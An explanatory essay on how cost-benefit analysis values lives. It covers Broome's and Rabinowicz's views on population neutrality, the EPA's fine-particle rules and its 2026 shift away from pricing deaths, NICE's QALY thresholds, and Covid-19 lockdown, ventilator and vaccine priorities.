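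The figure of 360 is too high, because every child has two parents and some of the survivors' partners would have had children with someone else. Crediting each parent with half of every child gives 180 life-years, still more than the survivors gain. If later generations have children at the same rate, each is three-quarters the size of the one before, and all the descendants add 720 life-years in total. With two children per couple, the generations would not shrink and the effect would never fade. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) expects effects like this to last indefinitely, because he sees no mechanism that would return the population to its old size.

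Economists nevertheless leave descendants out when they value road safety. The one exception Broome knew of was a theoretical paper from 1981. Broome thinks economists leave them out because of an intuition he shares, that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. He quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

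The intuition has limits, because almost everyone thinks it bad to create a person whose life would be full of suffering. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, also gives arguments for the intuition, which he takes from Narveson. A change seems to be an improvement only if it is better for someone, and existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would have been worse for her, but then there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. Similarly, a couple who decide against having a child have not failed anyone.

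A simpler explanation would be that the world is already crowded, but Broome points out that people who survive use resources just as new people do. If crowding made new lives bad on balance, it would also be a reason to spend less on saving existing ones. Greaves (2015), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, argues that unless the world is underpopulated, a premature death is probably much less bad for society than current estimates imply. Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, argues that debates about population often focus on the drawbacks of having more people and overlook the benefits. An analyst who includes effects on others therefore cannot assume that those effects are good or bad on balance.

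### Why only one level can be neutral

Broome eventually rejects the intuition, at least as a claim about what is good. Suppose a couple could have no child, or a child who would live for either 40 or 70 good years, and that nobody else would be affected.

| Outcome | Mother's good years | Child's good years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No child | 80 | – |
| Shorter-lived child | 80 | 40 |
| Longer-lived child | 80 | 70 |

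If "neutral" means "equally good", and adding a child at either level is neutral, then having the shorter-lived child and having the longer-lived one are each as good as having no child, and therefore as good as each other. But the longer life is better for the child and no worse for anyone else, so the two outcomes can't be equally good. At most one level of lifetime wellbeing can therefore be neutral. Adding someone above that level makes the world better, and adding someone below it makes the world worse.

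A defender can say instead that having the child is neither better nor worse than having no child, but not equally good either. Broome replies with another outcome, in which the child lives 70 years but her mother lives 70 instead of 80. This is better than the outcome with the shorter-lived child, since the child gains 30 years and the mother loses ten. Having the shorter-lived child is not worse than having no child, so the new outcome is not worse than having no child either. Yet it differs from having no child only in that the mother loses ten years, which is bad, and that there is an extra person, which is neutral by assumption. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because a neutral change cancels out a bad one, and objects that it no longer allows analysts to ignore changes in population.

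### A vague level and its effect on cost-benefit analysis

Broome's own view is that there is a single neutral level for adding a person, which is different from the neutral level for living used to compare bednets with therapy. If *ν* is that level, the value of a population is

the sum of (lifetime wellbeing − *ν*) for everyone who ever lives.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral* (Bykvist 2007) explains why *ν* is difficult to set. If lifetime wellbeing is measured in good years and *ν* is 10, a population of a million people with 80 good years each is worse than one of 71 million people with 11 each, which Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". If *ν* is 70, adding ten people with miserable lives, at −10 each, is better than adding 1,000 people with 69 good years each, because the totals are −800 and −1,000 after subtracting 70 for each person. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius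 pointed out this second problem, known as the "sadistic conclusion".

Bykvist thinks the sadistic conclusion is worse, and would set *ν* at the point where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Broome prefers a higher level, because he thinks it would be better if a life that was never better than a coma did not begin. He also suggests that the level is vague, so there is no fact about exactly where it lies. This softens both conclusions, but leaves analysts without an answer in many cases. The table counts only the 4.5 children in the simple calculation for programme B.

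| *ν*, in good years | Value of the children | Total for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 360 | 525 |
| 40 | 180 | 345 |
| 75 | 22.5 | 187.5 |

B gains more than A's 100 in every row. But if *ν* could lie anywhere from 40 to 75, there is no fact about whether B is better than C, which gains 200.

The problem is much greater for policies that change the population a lot. Suppose a climate policy prevents 10 million people from dying 40 years early, but also results in 20 million fewer births, and each of those lives would have had 70 good years. The policy gains 200 million good years if *ν* is 60 but loses 200 million if *ν* is 40. Broome expects global warming to change the number of people who ever live by more than the number it kills, though he does not predict whether the population effect will be a rise or a fall. In *Cost-benefit analysis and population* (2000), he calls the implications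 of a very vague level for cost-benefit analysis "incredible".

Discounting future wellbeing would shrink these effects, but Broome rejects it. At any rate high enough to shrink them much, the thousands of deaths in Caesar's wars would count as far worse than the millions in the Second World War. He is more sympathetic to treating neutrality as a view about duty. Even if a couple would make the world better by having a child, they do nothing wrong by not having one, and perhaps governments too have no responsibility for the size of the population. That would excuse analysts for leaving out descendants, but their totals would measure only the effects a government is responsible for, not how good a policy is overall.

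### Rabinowicz's defence of neutrality

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, argues that the intuition is compatible with greediness. The original intuition was only that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, and a change that is neutral in this sense can offset a loss. It should not be able to do so if "neutral" has the stronger meaning of leaving the value of the world exactly the same.

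Broome also objects that it is unclear why the two outcomes should be so hard to compare. The usual examples involve different kinds of value, such as a student torn between looking after his mother and fighting for his country, whereas adding a person seems to involve only more value of the same kind. Rabinowicz answers that calling one outcome "better" than another means that everyone ought to prefer it. If people may reasonably prefer either, neither is better, and they need not be equally good. In the example of the mother who loses ten years, someone who puts *ν* at 50 will favour having the child, because 140 − 2 × 50 is more than 80 − 50, but someone who puts it at 65 will not. Rabinowicz thinks that both preferences can be permissible, and that insisting on a single correct level is dogmatic.

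Another objection is that the neutral range must have vague edges, and that Broome's theory of vagueness then implies that no level is clearly neutral. The theory assumes that if it is unclear whether A is better than B, it must also be unclear whether B is better than A. Rabinowicz borrows a counterexample from Erik Carlson, in which two philosophers are equally good except that one is a better speaker, and it is unclear whether speaking well is part of being a good philosopher. It is then unclear whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but clear that the other one is not.

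These replies make neutrality coherent, and the appeal to permissible preferences explains how reasonable people can disagree about family size without any of them being mistaken. But the replies do not justify standard practice. Rabinowicz accepts that a policy that greatly changes the population can be neither better nor worse overall, however many people it kills. He says Broome's vague level has much the same effect, and Broome agrees that the two views differ little in practice. On either view, an analyst who leaves out the descendants in B has not shown that they make no difference.

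### Fewer deaths, fewer births

A more practical reply is that saving children may add few people, because parents tend to have fewer children when the ones they have survive. Some parents have another baby after a child dies, or have extra children in case one does. Breastfeeding also delays the next pregnancy, so mothers tend to conceive again sooner if a baby dies and breastfeeding stops early.

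The economist David Roodman reviewed the evidence for GiveWell in 2014 and concluded that the effect of preventing child deaths on births depends on how much couples already limit family size. Where they have about two children and use contraception, preventing one child's death leads to nearly one fewer birth, so the population hardly changes. In countries such as Niger and Mali, where families are large, he thought a reduction of a third to a half of a birth was more plausible. The estimates are uncertain because factors that reduce child deaths, such as better schooling for women, also reduce births directly.

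The reply therefore applies best to child health programmes in countries with low birth rates, and applies only partly in the countries where most malaria deaths occur. It barely applies to programme B, because most parents of 25-year-olds have finished having children.

It also creates a difficulty for anyone who counts added lives in full. Suppose that saving a newborn leads her parents to have one fewer child, and that either child would live 80 good years. An analyst who sets *ν* at zero must subtract 80 years for the child who is never born, so saving the newborn gains nothing. With Broome's formula, the missing child's life is worth 80 − *ν*, so saving the newborn gains *ν*. If *ν* is 40, that is half the gain in a standard analysis.

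## Three policy decisions and what the choice of method did to them

The choice of method greatly affects some real decisions and barely affects others. A limit on air pollution can pass a cost-benefit test under every method that gives lives much value, while a lockdown can pass or fail depending on how the analyst values deaths in old age.

### The 2024 limit on fine particles

Fine particles, or soot, from power plants, factories and vehicle exhausts can worsen heart and lung disease enough to kill. In February 2024 the EPA lowered the limit on their average yearly concentration from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. It estimated that in 2032 the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and 290,000 lost workdays.

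To produce such estimates, analysts predict how far pollution will fall, use health studies to work out how many deaths that will prevent, and multiply that number by the VSL. The EPA (2024) put the benefits in 2032 at $22 billion to $46 billion and the costs at $590 million, in 2017 prices. Power Magazine reports that the benefits were still $20 billion to $42 billion at a discount rate of 7 per cent.

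The upper estimate is about $10.2 million per death prevented, ignoring the much smaller value of avoiding illness. This table keeps the number of deaths at 4,500 and changes only the value of preventing each one.

| Value of each death prevented | Benefits in 2032 | Benefits minus costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10.2 million (implied by the EPA's figures) | $46 billion | $45.4 billion |
| $6.4 million (the 2002 senior discount, applied to everyone) | $29 billion | $28.4 billion |
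| $4.3 million (ten more years at $500,000 each, discounted at 3 per cent) | $19 billion | $18.6 billion |
| $500,000 (one more year) | $2.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
| No value | $0 | −$0.6 billion |

The standard passes as long as preventing a death is worth more than about $131,000. On the lower estimate of benefits, the break-even value is about $274,000, which is still less than the value assigned to one extra year of life. So counting years of life instead of deaths would not change the conclusion that this standard was worth its cost. The choice could matter more for how strict the standard should be, because each further cut in pollution tends to cost more than the last. The EPA (2024) also analysed limits of 8 and 10 micrograms.

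The EPA could not legally base its decision on any of these figures. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act bars the agency from considering costs when it sets national air-quality standards. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the duty to compare costs and benefits comes from presidential orders, which courts do not enforce. The EPA calculated the costs and benefits to inform the public and satisfy the White House.

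### Leaving the deaths unpriced

In its January analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the EPA (2026) explained why it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", because they relied on uncertain estimates of how pollution affects mortality, what preventing a death is worth and how to discount. It thought the uncertainty had grown as the air became cleaner. It also criticised its practice of multiplying tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, since a ton released near a city does more harm than one released far from people. It questioned whether to count benefits in places that already meet the national standards. The agency will keep reporting tons of emissions, and plans to put a dollar value on their effects again once it trusts the models.

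Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answer each of these arguments. Hubbell used to lead the EPA team that estimated such benefits. They point out that the agency had reported confidence intervals and alternative assumptions for decades, and that its software calculates the uncertainty in both the number of deaths and their value. When two major studies gave different death rates, the agency published both results instead of averaging them. Panels of outside scientists repeatedly reviewed and supported these methods.

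They also deny that meeting a national standard makes air harmless. Congress told the EPA to protect health with "an adequate margin of safety", and deciding what margin is adequate is a policy judgement. When the EPA set the 2024 standard, it wrote that studies still suggested a linear relationship between particles and mortality with no safe threshold, although the evidence was weaker below about 8 micrograms.

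Hubbell and Krupnick's best point is that costs are uncertain too, because companies often find cheaper ways to comply than regulators expect. Yet the turbine analysis covered this uncertainty in only six lines and reported costs to three significant figures.

The EPA's criticism of national averages is fair, but it is a reason to improve the modelling or widen the range of estimates. An analyst who thinks the benefits of the 2024 standard might be $5 billion or $46 billion still thinks they are above zero. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) similarly argues that the agency used to exaggerate these benefits but should not have removed them altogether.

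An EPA spokesperson told Axios that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*). EPA administrator Lee Zeldin also wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits, ABC News (2026) reported. Officials can do this by looking at the dollars and the pollution separately, but an effect without a dollar value counts as zero in a dollar total. The turbine analysis did not estimate deaths either, so a reader who wanted to weigh them against the money would have had to estimate the number first.

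The turbine rule shows how much this can hide. It tightened limits on nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles, for some new turbines, and loosened them for large, efficient turbines that run less than about half the time. The agency calculated that the rule would save industry between $33.8 million and $87.0 million overall at a 3 per cent discount rate, but it described the health effects only in words.

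The comparison was also uneven because the agency counted the fuel saved by the efficient turbines over their 30-year lives, but listed their extra emissions only up to 2032. In the agency's lower scenario, the turbines built in each year would save $10.4 million over their lives, after subtracting their higher purchase price, and would emit 47 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If the extra emissions also last 30 years, harm of about $11,000 per ton would cancel the savings at a 3 per cent discount rate. Publishing a break-even figure like this would let readers compare the savings with the emissions without the agency having to claim that it knows the exact harm.

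The change's effect on policy is uncertain. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Axios that the agency had mostly used these benefits to win support for its rules, and that he did not expect the new policy to change any outcome. Hubbell agrees that the policy has no direct effect on the legality of air-quality standards, but thinks the estimates help the agency choose its wider direction. He and Krupnick cite an earlier study of a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas. The study found that repeal looked worthwhile if only companies' savings were counted, but would leave society worse off once the lost benefits were included.

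The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the new wording would appear in the analysis of every proposal from the agency's air office, including the repeal of greenhouse-gas limits on power plants. Environmental and health groups sued over that repeal in September, according to Gopal's *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt* (2026). The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* notes that the turbine rule will cut emissions by much less than the Biden administration's proposal would have.

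The 2024 particle standard has survived so far. The EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike it down, partly because the agency's earlier leaders had ignored costs. The court unanimously refused on 26 June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). In July another court gave the EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that violate the standard (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*). Industry groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to review the June decision (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule*). The industry groups want the agency to weigh costs before it tightens a standard (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). On the agency's own 2024 figures, weighing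 costs would have favoured the tighter limit.

### The price of a QALY in England

NICE does not price deaths. Its committees compare a new drug with existing care by calculating

extra cost ÷ extra QALYs.

For more than 20 years, NICE committees usually accepted drugs that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and wanted stronger reasons as the cost approached and passed £30,000. On 1 December 2025 the British government announced that this range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000. The increase was part of a trade deal in which the United States agreed to spare British medicines from new tariffs. NICE had previously set its own threshold, so ministers sought a legal power to set it. The new range was due to apply from April 2026, and NICE expected it to allow three to five more recommendations of drugs, or new uses of drugs, each year.

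Since 2022 committees have also given extra weight to QALYs for people with severe illnesses. They compare the QALYs patients can expect under current care with what people of the same age and sex could expect without the illness. The weight depends on this gap, measured both in QALYs and as a share of the patients' remaining QALYs, and the committee uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. Suppose a drug costs £16,000 more than existing care and adds half a QALY.

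| QALYs the illness takes away | Weight | Weighted gain | Cost per weighted QALY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 12, and less than 85% | 1 | 0.5 | £32,000 |
| 12 to 18, or 85% to 95% | 1.2 | 0.6 | £26,700 |
| 18 or more, or at least 95% | 1.7 | 0.85 | £18,800 |

At the lowest weight, the drug was above the old range but falls inside the new one. It would have easily passed under both ranges at the highest weight.

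The weights replaced an end-of-life rule, which let committees accept drugs at up to about £50,000 per QALY if they extended the lives of patients who would otherwise live less than two years. The change affected Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer, which NICE rejected for one group of patients in July 2024 after deciding that they qualified for a weight of 1.2. With that weight, the top of the range equalled £36,000 per unweighted QALY. The increase in the range raises this to £42,000, which is still less than the old rule allowed for drugs that qualified.

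NICE also discounts QALYs, normally at 3.5 per cent a year, which affects the worked case. Without the programmes, everyone in A and B would lose all their remaining years, so both groups get the highest weight.

| Programme | QALYs after discounting | Weight | Weighted QALYs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 83 | 1.7 | 141 |
| B | 73 | 1.7 | 124 |
| C | 200 | 1 | 200 |

C comes first and B last. Without discounting, B would come first with 281 weighted QALYs, ahead of C with 200 and A with 170. The severity weights do not help the younger patients here, which counts against the view that such weights already account for fair innings.

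### What the same money would buy elsewhere

When NICE recommends a drug, the health service normally has to pay for it. If its budget is fixed, it has to cut other care, for example by employing fewer nurses or making patients wait longer for operations. A new drug therefore improves health overall only if it costs less per QALY than the care it displaces.

Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that cost in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence cost-effectiveness threshold* (2015). They compared death rates across parts of England that spent different amounts on the same kinds of disease, estimated how much extra spending reduced deaths, and extended the results to illness. Their central estimate was about £13,000 per QALY. At that price, £1 million buys 77 QALYs in ordinary care. Spent on drugs, it buys 40 at £25,000 per QALY, 29 at £35,000,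 and 17 at £59,500, the new upper limit for drugs with the highest severity weight.

The total losses may already be large. Huseyin Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England during 2000–20*, estimated that these drugs added 3.75 million QALYs at a cost of £75 billion. They calculated that the same money could have gained about 5 million QALYs elsewhere in the health service, at £15,000 per QALY. The drugs' average cost of £20,000 per QALY was at the bottom of NICE's old range, but by these estimates they still lost more health than they gained.

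The £13,000 estimate could be wrong, because areas that spend more may also differ in other ways, and extending the results from deaths to illness depends on assumptions. But the true figure would have to be almost twice as high for drugs at £25,000 per QALY to break even. High prices also encourage companies to develop drugs, which become cheap when patents expire, and a calculation at today's price can miss that benefit. However, Britain is a fairly small part of the market, so its prices may not affect worldwide research enough to make up the difference.

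Ministers could also add money to the health budget so that the drugs displace no other care. HM Treasury's figure of about £70,000 per QALY implies that people would willingly give up £35,000 of other spending for a healthy year. That is a reason to enlarge the health budget, but not to spend the extra money on drugs at £35,000 per QALY if clinics and operating theatres could provide a QALY for £13,000.

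Willingness to pay could also justify the increase by counting the jobs and exports that the tariff deal protects, which a cost-benefit analysis would include but a comparison of costs per QALY leaves out. The people who lose care are harder to see than the patients who get a new drug. A woman with breast cancer can tell a journalist which drug NICE has refused her, but hardly anybody whose operation is delayed by three weeks can trace this to an expensive medicine for someone else.

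### Covid-19 restrictions

Covid-19 raised the question of age in cost-benefit analysis again, because most of the people it killed were old. Linda Thunström and colleagues published one of the best-known early analyses, *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve for COVID-19* (2020). They estimated that social distancing in the United States would prevent 1.24 million deaths but reduce national income by $7.2 trillion more than uncontrolled spread would. At a VSL of $10 million, the benefits came to $12.4 trillion, about $5.2 trillion more than the costs.

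In *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?* (2021), Lisa Robinson, Ryan Sullivan and Jason Shogren examined how much such results depend on how age is treated. They applied three methods to the ages of Americans who had died of COVID-19: the same VSL for everyone, the same value for each year of life, and a VSL that rises until middle age and then falls. The table combines the average value per death under each method with Thunström and colleagues' figures for deaths and costs.

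| Method | Average value per Covid-19 death | Benefits | Benefits minus costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant VSL | $10.63 million | $13.2 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| Age-varying VSL | $8.31 million | $10.3 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| Constant VSLY | $4.47 million | $5.5 trillion | −$1.7 trillion |

The result for distancing depends on the method, unlike the result for fine particles. Distancing passes the cost-benefit test if preventing a death is worth more than about $5.8 million, a figure between those in the second and third rows.

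Letting the VSL vary with age still leaves the result uncertain, because analysts disagree about how fast it falls. *Does Social Distancing Matter?* (2020), by Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam, also used an age-varying VSL and valued 1.7 million prevented deaths at about $8 trillion, or roughly $4.7 million each. At that value, Thunström and colleagues' version of distancing would fail a cost-benefit test. Evidence on willingness to pay is thinnest for people over 70, who accounted for most of the deaths from the virus, so we cannot use it to determine how fast the VSL should fall at those ages.

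The estimates of deaths and costs may be less reliable than the values placed on a death. People would have stayed at home to some extent even without orders. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), by Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, compared American businesses on either side of borders between places with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60 per cent, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. If the orders caused only a small share of both the economic damage and the reduction in deaths, their net benefit is much smaller than the table suggests. But if the two shares are equal, the net benefit keeps the same sign, so the value placed on a death still matters.

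In Britain, the result depended partly on which official value per QALY the analyst used. In *"Stay at Home, Protect the National Health Service, Save Lives"*, David Miles and two colleagues (2020) used NICE's upper limit of £30,000. Their lowest estimate of the lockdown's cost was 40 per cent higher than their highest estimate of its benefit. At HM Treasury's £70,000 per QALY, that benefit would exceed that cost by about two-thirds. Under the assumptions they considered more realistic, the costs were over five times the benefits at NICE's limit and would still exceed them at the Treasury's value.

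NICE's threshold seems the wrong price for this decision because it limits what the health service pays for treatments from its own budget, whereas most of the cost of a lockdown fell on businesses, workers and schoolchildren. The amount of their own spending that people would give up for a healthy year is a better guide. A single total also doesn't show who bore the cost. Greenstone and Nigam found that about 90 per cent of the benefit went to people aged 50 and over, while many of the people who lost work or schooling were much younger. An analyst who gave extra weight to people who had lived fewer years, or had less money, would have judged the restrictions more harshly than one who counted every death equally.

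### Ventilators and vaccines

In March 2020, when doctors feared running out of ventilators, the Italian society of intensive-care doctors warned that hospitals might eventually need an age limit for intensive care. *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel et al., 2020) recommended saving as many people as possible who would then have a reasonable life expectancy. It treated adding more years as a secondary aim, partly because doctors in a crisis have little time to predict how long each patient will live. It recommended a lottery between patients with similar prospects.

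Douglas White and Bernard Lo (2020) proposed a points system in *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Patients get points for how likely they are to die in hospital and for other illnesses likely to kill them soon afterwards, and those with the fewest points get priority. If two patients tie, the younger one gets the ventilator because she has had less opportunity to live through the stages of life.

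In the worked case, a 75-year-old from A and a 25-year-old from B with the same chance of surviving their hospital stay would have equal points, because the points do not depend on survival ten years ahead. The tie-breaker would then favour the 25-year-old. But if her chance of surviving the stay were slightly lower, enough to put her one point behind, the 75-year-old would have priority, despite standing to gain 45 fewer years. A rule that maximised life-years would almost always choose the younger woman. The points system is therefore closer to counting lives than to counting years, with fair innings as a tie-breaker.

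Disabled people objected to some of the rules for the same reasons they object to QALYs. In its first guidance on intensive care for Covid-19, in March 2020, NICE told doctors to assess adults on a frailty scale based partly on how much help a person needs with everyday tasks. A healthy young man with a learning disability could score as frail on that scale. Within days, NICE told doctors not to use it for people under 65 or for those with stable long-term disabilities. The change made medical sense, because needing help to dress does not show that a patient is unlikely to survive on a ventilator.

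With COVID-19 vaccines, the aims of saving the most lives and saving the most years of life conflicted less than many people expected. Britain's vaccination committee put care-home residents and their carers first, then people over 80 and front-line health workers, and then worked down through the age groups. Joshua Goldstein, Thomas Cassidy and Kenneth Wachter (2021) showed in *Vaccinating the oldest against COVID-19 saves both the most lives and most years of life* that the two aims usually gave the same order, even though older people have fewer years left.

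This is because the risk of dying from Covid-19 rises with age much faster than remaining life expectancy falls. Suppose the risk triples every ten years, everyone is equally likely to catch the virus, and a dose protects only the person who receives it. The last column shows each group's score using the logarithm from the earlier comparison of young and old.

| Age | Risk of death (age 45 = 1) | Years lost per death | Relative years saved per dose | Relative gain with the logarithm |
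| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 1 | 36 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 65 | 9 | 19 | 171 | 2.3 |
| 85 | 81 | 6 | 486 | 5.5 |

All three methods put the 85-year-olds first, even the one that favours the young. The result could change if vaccinating younger people protected the old by slowing the spread of the virus. Kate Bubar and colleagues modelled this in *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus* (2021). Giving the first doses to adults aged 20 to 49 prevented the most infections, but in most of their scenarios, starting with people over 60 prevented the most deaths and saved the most years of life.

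Ventilators were different because everyone who needed one was already close to death. A 25-year-old and an 85-year-old in that position could have similar chances of survival with treatment, so a difference in risk no longer offset the difference in their remaining years. Trying to save as many years of life as possible could therefore lead officials to put the old first for vaccines and doctors to put the young first for ventilators.
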